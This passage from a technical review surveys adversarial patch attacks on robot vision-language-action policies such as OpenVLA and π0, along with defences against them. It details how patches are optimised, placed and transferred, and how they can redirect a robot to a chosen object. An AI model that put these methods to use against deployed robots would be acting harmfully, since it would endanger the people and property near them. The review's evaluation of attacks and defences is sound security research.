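The residual e(x) is whatever the map fails to explain. They further assume that adding the patch changes this residual by no more than a fixed amount ε. If Δz is the patch's effect on the surrogate's features and Δg is its effect on the target's, subtracting the equation for the clean image from the one for the patched image gives:

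Δg = Δz · A + Δe

The matrix can't shrink Δz by more than its smallest singular value, σ_min, and the residual can cancel at most ε of what remains. This gives the bound:

‖Δg‖ ≥ σ_min · ‖Δz‖ − ε

Suppose a patch moves the surrogate's features by 10 units and ε is 3. If σ_min is 0.5, the target's features must move by at least 2 units. If σ_min is 0.2, the bound is −1, which guarantees nothing because a distance can't be negative.

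To check whether the features are related in this way, Lu and colleagues fitted a linear map between two models' features for the same images. The map explained about 65% of the variation in the target's features (R² ≈ 0.654), and the most strongly related directions in the two feature spaces were almost perfectly correlated. This is good evidence that the two models share some visual structure, which makes transfer plausible.

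The R² value doesn't establish the bound, which depends on σ_min and ε, and the paper reports neither. R² is an average over many directions, while σ_min describes the single direction that the map shrinks most. Lu and colleagues suggest that the models share only a low-dimensional part of their feature spaces. If so, σ_min could be close to zero. A more useful bound would cover only the part of Δz that lies in the shared directions.

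The remaining 35% of the variation doesn't determine ε either, because the bound depends on how much the patch changes the residual, not on how large the residual is. Measuring ε would require comparing clean and patched images in both models. An optimised patch might also exploit directions peculiar to the surrogate, since it is optimised to produce the largest possible change in that model.

Even a valid bound would apply only to image features. The change in those features might not affect the target's later layers, or the robot might correct the resulting error. The paper also doesn't name the two models behind the R² figure, so it's unclear whether the figure applies to π0 or only to a relative of OpenVLA.

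### How well the patches transferred

Lu and colleagues built patches on a version of OpenVLA fine-tuned on LIBERO-Long and on the original OpenVLA, using images from BridgeData V2 for the latter. They tested the patches on OpenVLA-OFT, which has a separate model for each of the four LIBERO suites; on OpenVLA-OFT-w, a single model trained on all four; and on π0. The robot attempted each of the ten tasks in a suite ten times. The table gives average success rates, with the result for the best of Wang and colleagues' patches in brackets.

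| Target policy | No patch | Patch trained on LIBERO | Patch trained on BridgeData V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT-w | 98.25% | 5.75% (41.25%) | 40.25% (65.0%) |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 43.5% (60.75%) | 61.5% (84.5%) |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% (88.5%) | 83.5% (89.0%) |

The right-hand column also reports LIBERO runs. The paper calls its patches "physical" because they were trained using real photographs, as in Wang and colleagues' paper. The same simulated robot produced both columns, so the difference between them more likely comes from the training images. It can't come from the smoother motion and mechanical redundancy of a real robot, which Lu and colleagues suggest help to explain why this kind of transfer is harder.

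UPA-RFAS was clearly effective against OpenVLA's relatives, even though they don't use OpenVLA's action bins. OpenVLA-OFT's success rate under attack averaged 43.5%, but it varied widely between suites. It fell to 3% on LIBERO-Long, the suite used to fine-tune the surrogate, and was between 43% and 66% on the other three. Several of Wang and colleagues' patches also reduced success on LIBERO-Long to 3% or 4%, so the new method was little improvement there.

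Transfer to π0 was weak. Its success rate fell by 6 points with one patch and 8.5 with the other, and the comparison included no random patch. In another group's tests, described below, random patches alone raised π0's average failure rate by about 5 points. The mere presence of a patch could therefore account for most of the effect on π0, but not for the near-total failure of OpenVLA-OFT-w.

#### Patch size

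Larger patches transferred better to OpenVLA-OFT. With a BridgeData patch covering 3% of the image, the average task success rate was 79.75%. It fell to 61.5% at 5% coverage, 39.0% at 7% and 20.75% at 10%. The trend was less regular within individual suites. Increasing coverage from 7% to 10% reduced success on the Object suite from 78% to 6%, but raised it on the Spatial suite from 28% to 41%.

This comparison includes no random patches of matching sizes, so it doesn't show how much of the increase comes from better optimisation and how much from extra clutter. A physical attacker could cover more of the frame by using a larger sheet or placing it closer to the camera.

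#### A short trial on a real robot

At the end of their appendix, Lu and colleagues report a trial on a real robot. They tried grasping, placement and manipulation tasks "3 times", with patches in different positions, and the robot failed every time. They describe this as a qualitative assessment under black-box conditions.

The trial shows that transfer to a physical robot may be possible, but it doesn't provide a reliable success rate. If "3 times" means three attempts at each task, nine failures out of nine would be consistent with a true failure rate as low as about 66%. The paper doesn't identify the robot or its policy, or report a success rate without the patch or a result for a control patch.

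### Direct attacks on π-type policies

The weak transfer to π0 could mean that π0 is hard to fool, or that a patch built on OpenVLA exploits features π0 doesn't rely on. Attacking π0 directly helps distinguish between the two.

#### Disrupting the image encoder

Xu and colleagues made such an attack in *Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models*. Their Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (EDPA) increases the difference between clean and patched image features and changes how closely each image square matches the words of the instruction. "Model-agnostic" means the attack doesn't depend on the format of the robot's actions. The attacker still needs the encoder's weights, but not the large language model's.

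With direct access to the encoder, EDPA raised π0's average failure rate in LIBERO from 14.7% to 46.1%, while random patches raised it to 19.4%. OpenVLA-OFT's failure rate rose from 2.8% to 64.8% with EDPA and to 14.3% with random patches. Both policies use a third-person camera and a wrist camera, and Xu and colleagues gave each camera its own digital patch. They did not model how a single printed patch would appear to both cameras at once.

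When patches built on each policy's base model were tested on the fine-tuned version, OpenVLA-OFT failed in 29.8% of rollouts and π0 in 23.9%. For π0, that was only 4.5 percentage points more than with random patches. Patches transferred much more easily between tasks. Those made for π0 on the Spatial suite worked about as well on the other three suites as patches made specifically for them.

#### Disrupting the first denoising step

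Tae and Lee (2026), in *DRIFT*, produced a much stronger attack by targeting how π0 generates its actions. π0 starts with a chunk of random numbers, A, and refines it over K = 10 steps:

A(τ + 1/K) = A(τ) + (1/K) · v(A(τ), o)

Here o contains the camera images, the instruction and the robot's joint readings. The network outputs v, called the velocity, which determines how the chunk changes at each step.

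DRIFT compares the velocity at the first step with and without the patch. It looks for a patch that maximises the average squared difference over a set of images:

average of ‖v(A(0), o_patched) − v(A(0), o)‖²

An error at the first step changes the input to the second, and so on through the remaining steps. Computing only the first step also takes about a tenth of the computation needed for the full sequence.

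Attacking more of the early steps made the patch weaker. DRIFT prevented 99.8% of π0's normal successes when it targeted only the first step, but 77.5% when it targeted the first three. Changes to the patch that increased the error at one step could reduce it at another, so the steps' gradients partly cancelled. Tae and Lee tested this explanation with an established method for reducing such conflicts. In that experiment, the method raised the three-step attack's result from 92% to 100%.

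The patch is 32 pixels wide and covers about 2% of the wrist camera's image, at the bottom centre, where the gripper appears. Tae and Lee trained it on frames from the Spatial suite and tested it on all four suites, with 100 rollouts per suite and three random seeds. In five rollouts they examined closely, the patch made the gripper close within the first seven control steps, long before it reached an object. Without the patch, the gripper first closed after about 46 steps on average.

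DRIFT also prevented 99.3% of the normal successes of π0.5, the successor to π0, but needed a patch 64 pixels wide, or about 8% of the image. Random patches prevented only 3.7% on π0 and 6.5% on π0.5, so optimisation caused nearly all of the effect. DRIFT's lead over EDPA is harder to interpret because Tae and Lee reimplemented EDPA with a single patch and 500 updates, whereas Xu and colleagues used two patches and up to 50,000 updates.

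All of these tests used digital overlays. The proposed physical attack is a sticker on the gripper, about 2 to 3 centimetres wide. This avoids some of the usual problems with a wrist camera, because the sticker would move with the camera and stay at roughly the same distance and angle. But the attacker would have to touch the robot to attach the sticker, and Tae and Lee did not print it or test it under real light.

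#### What direct attacks imply for transfer

The table compares average failure rates for π0 in LIBERO. The figures from Tae and Lee were converted to failure rates from the share of normal successes that a patch prevented.

| Test | Model used to build the patch | No patch | Random patch | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and colleagues, LIBERO patch | OpenVLA | 8.0% | Not reported | 14.0% |
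| Lu and colleagues, BridgeData patch | OpenVLA | 8.0% | Not reported | 16.5% |
| Xu and colleagues, transfer | Base π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 23.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, direct | Fine-tuned π0 | 14.7% | 19.4% | 46.1% |
| Tae and Lee, transfer | π0.5 | 5.0% | Not reported at this size | 28.0% |
| Tae and Lee, direct | Fine-tuned π0 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 99.8% |

The direct attacks show that π0 isn't inherently robust to patches, but they don't contradict the weak transfer result. DRIFT provides further evidence for that result. A 64-pixel patch built on π0 prevented 8.9% of π0.5's normal successes, compared with 6.5% for a random patch of the same size. Transfer from π0.5 to π0 was stronger, at 24.7%, but still far below the direct attack. Two closely related policies can therefore both be vulnerable to patches even though a patch built for one works much less well on the other.

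A company that deploys a published version of π0 unchanged therefore has little protection, because anyone can download the same weights. Private fine-tuning may help, since EDPA patches transferred weakly from the base model. Tae and Lee did not run the more demanding test of whether a DRIFT patch built on base π0 works on a fine-tuned version.

### Retraining the image encoder

Some defenders have responded by retraining the image encoder to produce normal features even when a patch is in view. This adds nothing to the time the robot needs for each control step, unlike the *RECLAIM* filter in the previous section. Xu and colleagues start with a copy of the original encoder, E₀, and train the new encoder, E, to minimise:

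α · ‖E(x) − E₀(x)‖² + (1 − α) · ‖E(x′) − E₀(x)‖²

The first term keeps the features of a clean image x close to their original values. The second makes the patched image x′ produce the features of the clean one. The software generates new EDPA patches throughout training and periodically restarts them from random pixels, so that the encoder doesn't learn to resist only one pattern.

Retraining reduced OpenVLA's average failure rate under EDPA from 100% to 65.8%. Without an attack, the average failure rate rose slightly, from 25.3% to 26.8%, but results varied between suites. It rose from 12.0% to 17.3% on the Object suite and fell from 26.9% to 22.8% on the Goal suite. Xu and colleagues tested the retrained policy only in simulation.

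#### Structure-aware fine-tuning

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that a defence should also preserve where the policy directs its attention. They demonstrated the problem with a new attack, AGSD, which combines feature disruption with a term that draws attention from the action tokens to the patch. Their defence uses the original model as a teacher and trains the encoder of a copy, the student, to match it in three respects:

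- The features of each image square should point in the same direction as the teacher's.
- The tokens that determine the action should distribute their attention over the image as they do in the teacher.
- The similarities between different squares should stay the same, especially for squares relevant to the instruction.

The table shows OpenVLA's average failure rates across the four LIBERO suites, as reported by Zhang and colleagues.

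| Condition | Original encoder | Encoder retraining | Structure-aware fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.2% | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Random patch | 49.5% | 27.2% | 24.6% |
| UADA | 97.3% | 78.3% | 26.8% |
| EDPA | 100% | 65.8% | 27.4% |
| AGSD | 100% | 96.6% | 28.6% |

In these simulated tests, structure-aware fine-tuning restored nearly all of OpenVLA's normal performance under attack and barely reduced its performance without an attack. On the Spatial suite, removing the attention term raised the failure rate under AGSD from 17.0% to 87.5%, while removing the feature term raised the failure rate without an attack from 14.4% to 31.6%.

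Zhang and colleagues probably copied the encoder-retraining results in the first four rows from the earlier paper instead of running the tests again, because the suite averages are identical. The AGSD result for their own defence is more informative, because they re-optimised the patch against the defended model. But AGSD works by redirecting attention, which the defence trains the model to resist. A patch optimised to change the defended model's actions directly would be a harder test.

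Zhang and colleagues also report higher failure rates for AGSD than for EDPA on OpenVLA-OFT and π0, and describe this as transfer between architectures. But they don't clearly state which model they used to build each patch, and some of the patches they show were optimised specifically for OpenVLA-OFT. These results therefore don't establish how well AGSD transfers.

#### Testing the defences on a real arm

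Zhang and colleagues tested both defences on a physical PiPER arm. The tasks were picking up and placing an object, opening a drawer, and stacking objects. The team ran 100 trials of each task in every condition, varying the objects' starting positions and the camera's viewpoint and distance from the scene.

The undefended policy succeeded in 72.0% of trials without a patch and 23.0% with a printed AGSD patch. Under attack, success was 40.7% with encoder retraining and 65.0% with structure-aware fine-tuning. The difference between the defences is fairly convincing given the number of trials. It's less clear how much of the undefended policy's drop came from the optimised pattern, because the paper reports no success rate for a printed random patch.

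The paper also reports no clean trial of either defended policy on the arm, so the loss in clean performance is known only in simulation. Another reason the physical test was easier for the defence is that each policy faced the same printed patch, whereas the simulated AGSD test used one re-optimised against the defence. An attacker who obtained the defended policy's weights could design and print a new patch.

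Both groups applied their defences only to OpenVLA. Zhang and colleagues note that extending theirs to a flow-matching policy would require finding the visual pathways that play the same role in generating actions. Tae and Lee tried a simpler defence, JPEG compression, against DRIFT. At a quality setting of 50 or below, it reduced the attack's success to 12% or less on three suites and about 16% to 21% on LIBERO-Long, while clean success stayed between 71% and 100% across all tested settings. When they designed the patch to account for compression, the attack's success at quality 50 rose from 2% to 28.7%. The original patch evidently depended on fine detail, which a printer or a slightly blurred wrist camera might also remove.

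## Printed patches made with limited knowledge of the target robot

The simulated transfer tests varied how much the attacker knew about the model. In a real workplace the attacker would also have to find out what the robot sees during a task, which objects it will handle and where its cameras are. Two studies from 2026 withhold different parts of this knowledge. Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, let the attacker record only the start of a task but leave the target model within reach. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, do the reverse: the attacker never touches the target model but knows the layout of the scene exactly. Both groups also printed patches and tried them on real robots. (Xiaofei Wang, the lead author of the partially observable attack, is not the Wang who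 attacked OpenVLA in 2024.)

### Designing a patch from the opening frames

The 2024 attack trained its patches on recordings of complete tasks. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues argue that a real attacker would see far less. Their attacker sees only the first 10 to 40 control steps of simulated tasks that may run for 220 to 520 steps, and gets the camera images, the robot's actions and the gripper positions from those steps. The attacker then fixes one patch, which stays in the same place for the rest of the rollout.

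The attack described as "gray-box" limits only the attacker's view of the task. It uses the target's attention maps and computes gradients to update the patch, so the attacker needs nearly as much access as in a white-box attack.

#### Choosing the place

The software looks at the last recorded frame and measures how strongly each word of the instruction attends to each of the 256 squares in the image. For every square it keeps the highest value:

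S(i, j) = max over words z of A(z, i, j)

It then slides a window three squares wide over this map and puts the patch where the total is highest. The window is 42 pixels on each side and covers about 3.5% of the image. With K at 30, using only the last frame gave an average failure rate of 81.0%, slightly higher than the 77.7% from averaging over all the recorded frames.

#### Grounding and curvature

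One part of the objective disturbs grounding, the model's matching of words to things in the picture. For each noun in the instruction, such as "bowl", the software calculates the centre of the model's attention with and without the patch, and the attack rewards the squared distance between the two. If the patch moves the centre three squares across and four down, that noun contributes 3² + 4² = 25. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues treat this shift as a convenient proxy, since a change in attention doesn't prove that the robot has mistaken one object for another.

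The other part disturbs the robot's path. Robot arms usually move smoothly, and curvature measures how sharply a path bends:

κ = ‖r′ × r″‖ / ‖r′‖³

Here r is the gripper's position over time, and r′ and r″ are its first and second derivatives. A straight line has zero curvature, and a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres has a curvature of 10 per metre. The software takes the recorded path, extends it in 100 random directions, fits a smooth curve through each extended path, and keeps the direction u that produces the sharpest bend. The patch then has to make the policy's predicted movements, â, point along u. With the weights that Xiaofei Wang and colleagues chose, the attacker maximises:

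Σ d² + 12 · Σ cos(â, u)

The first sum runs over frames and nouns, and the second over frames, so the optimisation never calculates the curvature of the path under attack. It pushes the arm in one awkward direction chosen in advance, much as an attack on the direction of travel would. In simulation with K at 30, removing the grounding term lowered the average failure rate from 81.0% to 64.2%, and removing the direction term lowered it to 67.0%.

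### The partially observable attack in simulation

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues pasted the patch digitally into LIBERO images and ran 1,000 rollouts per suite against OpenVLA. The average failure rate rose from 58.7% when the attack used frames from the first 10 steps to 81.0% with the first 30, then levelled off. With the same frames, UADA caused failure rates of 23.6% and 58.9% respectively. The comparison puts UADA at a disadvantage, because every attack was limited to 50 iterations, whereas the original UADA method updated each patch 100,000 times.

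The paper also gives no failure rates without a patch for the simulated tests, and one result suggests that the reported figures aren't ordinary failure rates. Under UADA with K at 10, only 12.0% of rollouts failed on LIBERO-Long, but in tests by Wang, Xu and Li, OpenVLA failed in 47% of rollouts on that suite with no patch. Perhaps Xiaofei Wang and colleagues counted only rollouts that the robot had completed without a patch. Their second metric, which gives partial credit for delays, needs such a rollout for comparison.

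The experiments also had no random or blank patch for comparison, which matters more for this attack than for most. The parts of the image that the model attends to most are likely to contain the object it has to pick up, so the patch may cause failures just by covering that object. In *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, a plain grey square placed at random cut OpenVLA's average success in LIBERO from 68.8% to 48.2%. A grey square over the most important part of the image would probably reduce it further. Xiaofei Wang and colleagues found that attention-based placement beat random placement on the Goal suite, but we would expect that result whether the failures came from the patch's pattern or from what it covered.

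A real attacker would also have to record one run and use the patch on a later one, when the objects may have moved. Computing a patch from 30 steps took about 50 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. At OpenVLA's usual six steps a second, the longest permitted Spatial rollout would end in less than 40 seconds, before the attacker had started to print. The simulation avoids this problem by applying each patch to the rest of the rollout it was computed from.

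### The 18-centimetre print

Xiaofei Wang and colleagues ran their physical trials on a ROKAE xMate ER7 Pro arm with a two-fingered gripper and one overhead Intel RealSense D455 camera. They mounted a printed patch, 18 centimetres square, on a rigid support in the workspace, roughly facing the camera. OpenVLA controlled the arm, which attempted each of two tasks 50 times with the patch and 50 times without it.

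| Task | Success without patch | Success with printed patch |
|---|---|---|
| Put the ranch bottle into the pot | 72% | 12% |
| Move the tiger from the red bowl to the grey bowl | 58% | 8% |

Across the tasks Xiaofei Wang and colleagues tested, success fell from 65 trials in 100 to 10 in 100, far more than chance could explain. This is better evidence than the 2024 UR10e trial because the robot also performed each task without the patch, and the paper reports each task's results separately. However, the researchers did not test a printed control patch, so some of the 55-point drop may come from having a bright board in front of the camera.

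The arm ran OpenVLA, the model they had attacked in simulation, so they already knew the policy. The method also requires the target's attention maps. They don't say whether they had fine-tuned the model for their laboratory, how many opening frames they used to make the printed patch, or whether the patch was in view from the first step. The trial therefore confirms that a printed patch can badly disrupt a known policy, but it provides little evidence of how much an attacker needs to have watched beforehand.

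In simulation, Xiaofei Wang and colleagues also applied the method to Hume, a VLA with a different design, and reached an average failure rate of 84.2% with K set to 30. They apparently made those patches on Hume itself, which would make this a second direct attack rather than a test of transfer. They acknowledge that the method doesn't cover fully black-box policies.

### A patch beneath the chosen object

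In Liu and colleagues' object-associated patch attack (OAPA), the attacker chooses an object and puts the patch under it. The attack aims to make the robot mishandle that object, not take a different one. The pattern stays the same when the attacker chooses another object.

The patches were built on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a robot policy that also learns to predict how the scene will change and uses that prediction to act. They were then tested on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on two VLAs, OpenVLA-OFT and π0. The optimisation used no weights, gradients or test results from these four policies.

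#### One patch in two cameras

Many earlier attacks on policies with two cameras pasted a separate patch into each image. A single printed sheet can't show each camera an independent pattern, because its appearance in one view determines its appearance in the other. Liu and colleagues represent the patch as a square 25 centimetres wide at a specific position on the simulated table, divided into 50 by 50 coloured cells, each 5 millimetres across.

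For each camera, the software projects the four corners of the square into the image and uses the resulting homography to draw the pattern in perspective. It then decides which pixels of the patch the camera can see. If z_patch is the distance from the camera to the patch at a given pixel and z_scene is the distance to whatever was already there, it draws the patch only where:

z_patch ≤ z_scene + δ

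The small tolerance δ allows for rounding errors. If the table is 80 centimetres from the camera and the gripper is 60 centimetres away along the same line, the pixel keeps showing the gripper. The patch can therefore lie under a mug without covering it in the image. The software applies the same random rotation, brightness and contrast to both views because they show the same sheet under the same light.

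In the tests, the LIBERO simulator rendered the patch as a flat object in the scene, with no random transformations. This is a stricter test than the digital overlays used for most results on transfer.

#### Training across ten tasks

A patch that pushes the arm to the left may ruin one task and help with another, so Liu and colleagues don't target a particular wrong movement. FastWAM outputs actions in chunks of 32, and just before the output it has one list of numbers for each action. The researchers design the patch to change these lists as much as possible, whatever the correct actions are.

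In each of 8,000 updates, the software takes one recorded moment from each of the ten LIBERO-Long tasks and puts the patch beneath the first movable object named in the instruction. It runs FastWAM on the clean and patched images with the same instruction, joint readings and starting noise, so only the patch can cause a difference. It then averages the ten results.

Liu and colleagues trained one patch for each of two measures of change. If h contains the clean numbers and h_p the patched ones, they are:

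D_RMS = ‖h_p − h‖ / ‖h‖
D_cosine = 1 − cos(h_p, h)

Doubling every number in h gives a D_RMS of 1 but a D_cosine of 0, because the direction is unchanged. Rotating h by 90 degrees without changing its length gives a D_RMS of about 1.41 and a D_cosine of 1. The choice between the two measures made little difference to the results.

### OAPA in simulation and in print

The table shows average success over the four suites, with 400 rollouts in each cell. The random patch had the same size and position as the others.

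| Policy | No patch | Random patch | RMS patch | Cosine patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM (used for training) | 95.5% | 62.3% | 35.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 41.8% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 41.3% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 24.3% | 26.0% |

Average success across the four unseen policies fell from 96.7% to 85.5% with the random patch and to 39.1% with the RMS patch, so most of the damage came from the pattern. The exception is FastWAM, whose success fell by 33 points with the random patch alone. On the Spatial suite, the RMS patch was no more effective than the random one against FastWAM (58% success with the RMS patch, 55% with the random one), even though Liu and colleagues had built the RMS patch on that model.

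The effect on π0 is much stronger than in the earlier transfer tests. Liu and colleagues also rebuilt UPA-RFAS, the feature-based attack, on FastWAM, at the same size and position as their own patch. This version cut π0's success to 49.0%, whereas success stayed at or above 83.5% when the attack's inventors built it on OpenVLA. Transfer to π0 is evidently possible with a more suitable surrogate, a larger patch and a better position, though the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

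The attack's effectiveness depended on the patch's position. π0 succeeded in 50.0% of rollouts when the RMS patch was in the centre of the table instead of under the object, and in 77.0% when it was in the lower-right corner of the view. The other policies showed a similar pattern. An attacker who can leave a poster on the bench but can't slide it beneath the right object would have a much weaker attack.

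To test whether the patch could target a particular object, Liu and colleagues used the six LIBERO-Long tasks in which the robot must move two objects. They moved the patch from beneath the first object to beneath the second. The robot completed the task in 10 of 300 rollouts with the RMS patch and 7 of 300 with the cosine patch. It handled the first object correctly in 87% and 90% of the failures, respectively. The attack was less selective against π0, for which these figures were 63% and 69%.

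This supports the claim that the patch's position determines which object is affected, but the order of the tasks may exaggerate the effect. The robot handles the second object later, so any disturbance that builds up over time would produce the same pattern. The test had no random patch under the second object, and Liu and colleagues did not report how often the robot completed the second task when the patch was under the first object.

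Liu and colleagues then printed both patches and report that they disrupted manipulation by a real robot. The main paper gives no success rates and leaves the robot, the procedure and the results to a supplement. The report establishes that the patches had some physical effect, but not how large it was or whether the robot ran a policy that was not used to make them. The strong evidence that OAPA works against unseen policies comes from the simulator.

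### What an attacker can know

An attacker rarely has everything or nothing. The attacks below require quite different things.

| Attack | Access to a model | Other knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Partially observable attack | The target's attention maps and gradients | The instruction, and the images, actions and gripper positions from the opening steps |
| OAPA | The weights of a different policy | Recorded tasks, camera parameters, depth and object positions |
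| Ancestor attack | The weights of the public image-and-text model behind the target | Images and instructions resembling the target's tasks |
| Query attack | The target's actions in response to submitted images | Images and instructions to submit |

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) presents the query attack and a white-box version of it. An attacker is unlikely to be able to send images to a robot in a closed workshop, but might be able to send them to a policy that a company rents out over the internet.

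The argument for taking white-box results seriously is that companies usually fine-tune a public model instead of paying to train their own. Wang, Xu and Li therefore expect a patch designed on the public model to work on private models fine-tuned from it. *TRAP* (2026), an attack on policies that reason in words before acting, makes the same argument. However, its test on one such policy, MolmoAct, went in the opposite direction, applying a patch made on a fine-tuned version to the pretrained one.

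The ancestor attack targets Prismatic-7B, a public model that connects images and text. OpenVLA and another VLA, UniVLA, both descend from this model. The attack looks for a patch that changes the image features the language model receives and weakens the representation of relevant objects, colours and positions in Prismatic's middle layers. The patch covers 5% of the image, at a random position in both training and testing.

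Patches built on Prismatic with LIBERO images cut OpenVLA's average success to 33.2%, compared with 49.0% for a random patch. For UniVLA the figures were 46.0% and 67.6%. Images from BridgeData V2 worked about as well, so the attacker didn't need pictures of the target's own tasks. OpenVLA therefore kept part of Prismatic's weakness despite large-scale training on robot demonstrations. A company that fine-tunes OpenVLA on a few hundred of its own demonstrations probably changes the model much less, so its version probably keeps weaknesses from OpenVLA. Consistent with this, a patch that Lu and colleagues built on OpenVLA made OpenVLA-OFT-w fail almost completely.

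Much of the evidence against the threat from these patches comes from the same experiments. OpenVLA's success rate was 43.8% with a patch built on LLaVA-1.5, which shares its language model but not its image encoders. The rate was 48.7% with a patch built on PaliGemma, which worked no better than a random patch. An attacker who guesses the wrong ancestor gains almost nothing, and a company can keep the ancestor secret. Even using the right ancestor didn't help against π0.5, which descends from PaliGemma. Its success rate was 93.6% under the attack and 94.6% with a random patch.

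The ancestor study suggests that this failure occurred because training π0.5 changed the features it inherited, and because its repeated denoising smooths out errors before they reach the arm. Denoising is doubtful as a general protection, since π0.5 failed almost completely under DRIFT's direct attack despite using it. A mismatch between the two models' features is the more likely reason, and OAPA's success against π0 suggests that choosing a better surrogate can partly overcome such a mismatch.

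Sceptics can also ask why an attacker would bother with a patch, since someone who can slide a print under a mug can also move the mug or cover the camera. Wang, Xu and Li tested a crude alternative in LIBERO, adding a natural-looking second robot arm to the camera's view. OpenVLA's average success fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. The attacker seems to need to know only what the robot looks like. This weakens the case for worrying about optimised patches in particular, but it gives little reassurance about the policies. A patch does have some advantages, because it can pass for a poster or a place mat and the attacker can leave before the robot starts work.

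Most of the evidence from physical robots comes from attacks on OpenVLA, a model that anyone can download. The trials on the UR10e, PiPER and ROKAE arms all used it, as did one by Wang, Xu and Li, in which a WidowX arm had to put a yellow duck into a blue bowl. The arm succeeded in 19 of 20 trials without an attack and in 5 of 20 with a UPA patch. When the researchers added a check that compares the camera image with the joint sensors, it detected the patch in all 20 attacked trials, and the arm succeeded in 16 of them. They don't specify which images or which version of OpenVLA they used to design the patch, so the trial doesn't show whether a private version would have been safer.

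White-box results are therefore a fair guide to the danger for a robot that runs published weights, and probably for one that runs a lightly adapted OpenVLA, but a poor guide for a policy with an unknown base model and its own camera arrangement. OAPA's two-camera method requires the position and lens parameters of each camera during training. An attacker could estimate these for a fixed camera from a few photographs of the room, but would find it harder to learn how the software crops and resizes the image, or exactly how the wrist camera is mounted. Liu and colleagues tested four unseen policies, all in LIBERO's simulated scenes, so their results show the effect of changing the model but not of moving the camera.

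## Patches that redirect the robot to a chosen object or action

A patch can make a robot fail by spoiling just one necessary movement, such as closing the gripper around an object. To make the robot pick up a knife when its user asked for a carrot, a fixed patch has to keep producing the right movements as the camera image changes. The arm must turn towards the knife, descend beside it, close the gripper at the right moment and lift.

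Suppose the attacker's chosen task takes 20 decisions, and the patch produces a good enough decision 95% of the time. If the robot can't recover from a mistake and the errors are independent, the redirection succeeds in 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of attempts. The instructed task would still fail nearly every time, because the arm spends the rollout heading somewhere else.

*Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) measured both task failure and redirection in one experiment on a physical PiPER arm. It used a backdoor rather than a patch. The attacker adds a few altered demonstrations to the training data so that a particular object, here a blue cup, triggers a different behaviour. With the cup present, the arm failed its instructed task in 72 of 80 trials and completed the attacker's task in 46. The gap between those two counts is a little smaller than it looks, because the arm also failed in 32 of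 80 trials without the cup.

Papers use "targeted" for several aims, most of them easier than redirecting a robot to a chosen object or action. The 2024 attack on OpenVLA forced individual action values towards a chosen number, and Liu and colleagues' patch disrupts the handling of whichever object lies on it. Neither attack requires the robot to complete a task. Liu and colleagues point out that choosing how a policy deviates is different from choosing which object is affected.

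A robot's failure at its task is also poor evidence that an attacker controls it. In *SteerTrace*, Dai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a faint pattern to every camera frame of several simulated world action models, changing each pixel by at most 4 of 255 brightness levels. On LIBERO-Long, random noise of the same strength cut one model's success rate from 94% to 52%, but shifted the attacked action value by less than 1% of half its range. The optimised pattern shifted that value towards the attacker's choice by 58% of half its range and cut the success rate to zero. However, it only pushed the arm in one direction and did not make it complete a task for the attacker.

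### Why copying a recorded path can fail

In *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026) tried to redirect diffusion policies, a type of visuomotor policy, by recording what the policy does when the goal is somewhere else and training a patch to reproduce those actions. This produced no usable patch for any of their four tasks. They give two reasons. The policy may behave badly when its goal is in an unfamiliar place, which makes it a poor source of actions for the patch to reproduce. Small deviations also accumulate until the recorded actions no longer suit the robot's position.

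The researchers had an operator correct the errors by watching the robot and switching between four patches, each of which biased its movement in one direction. Operators reached their targets in every trial, including on a physical wheeled robot. A single patch produced the intended direction on that robot in only 74.5% to 97.3% of tests, depending on how the policy generated its actions, so the operator's corrections mattered. The patches were digital overlays that software inserted into the camera stream, and each filled a quarter of the image. A printed sheet can't change as the robot moves, so an attacker who uses one has to build all the corrections into a single fixed pattern.

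### Changing the robot's reasoning

*TRAP*, which appeared at ICML 2026, a major machine-learning conference, makes this problem easier by attacking VLAs that produce a plan before they act. Developers add this step, called chain-of-thought reasoning, to help a policy cope with new scenes. The three policies in the study reason in different forms:

- GraspVLA predicts a box around the object it should grasp, then a grasp pose, and then a chunk of continuous movements.
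- MolmoAct predicts the depth of the scene and a path across the image, then outputs actions as bins.
- InstructVLA writes the next subtask in words, then generates continuous movements.

Before making any patches, the researchers tested how much the policy's reasoning controls its movement. In the masking experiment, they let the policy reason normally but hid the instruction while it generated its actions. GraspVLA still completed 92.6% of tasks, compared with 94.2% when the instruction was visible. In the shuffling experiment, they paired the reasoning for one task, such as picking up an apple, with the instruction for another, such as picking up a knife. GraspVLA completed the task in its reasoning in 94.2% of attempts and the task in its instruction in none. An attacker who can move GraspVLA's box can therefore choose what it picks up.

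The other two policies were less one-sided. The researchers compared the gripper's path with the normal paths for both tasks:

score = (s_A − s_B) / (s_A + s_B)

Here s_A measures how similar the arm's path is to the path for the task in the reasoning, and s_B measures how similar it is to the path for the task in the instruction. A score of 1 means the arm followed the reasoning, and −1 means it followed the instruction. GraspVLA averaged 0.53, while MolmoAct and InstructVLA each averaged about 0.05. Scores for the latter two clustered around zero, so in most of their attempts the arm followed neither path clearly.

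#### The combined loss

To obtain targets for the patch, the researchers ran each policy without a patch under two instructions in the same scene. If the user's instruction is "pick up carrot", the recording for "pick up knife" supplies the target reasoning and the target actions. The patch then minimises:

L_reasoning + λ₁ · L_action + λ₂ · L_content + λ₃ · L_smooth

The reasoning term is:

L_reasoning = − Σₜ log P(r*ₜ | r*₁ … r*ₜ₋₁, x′, I)

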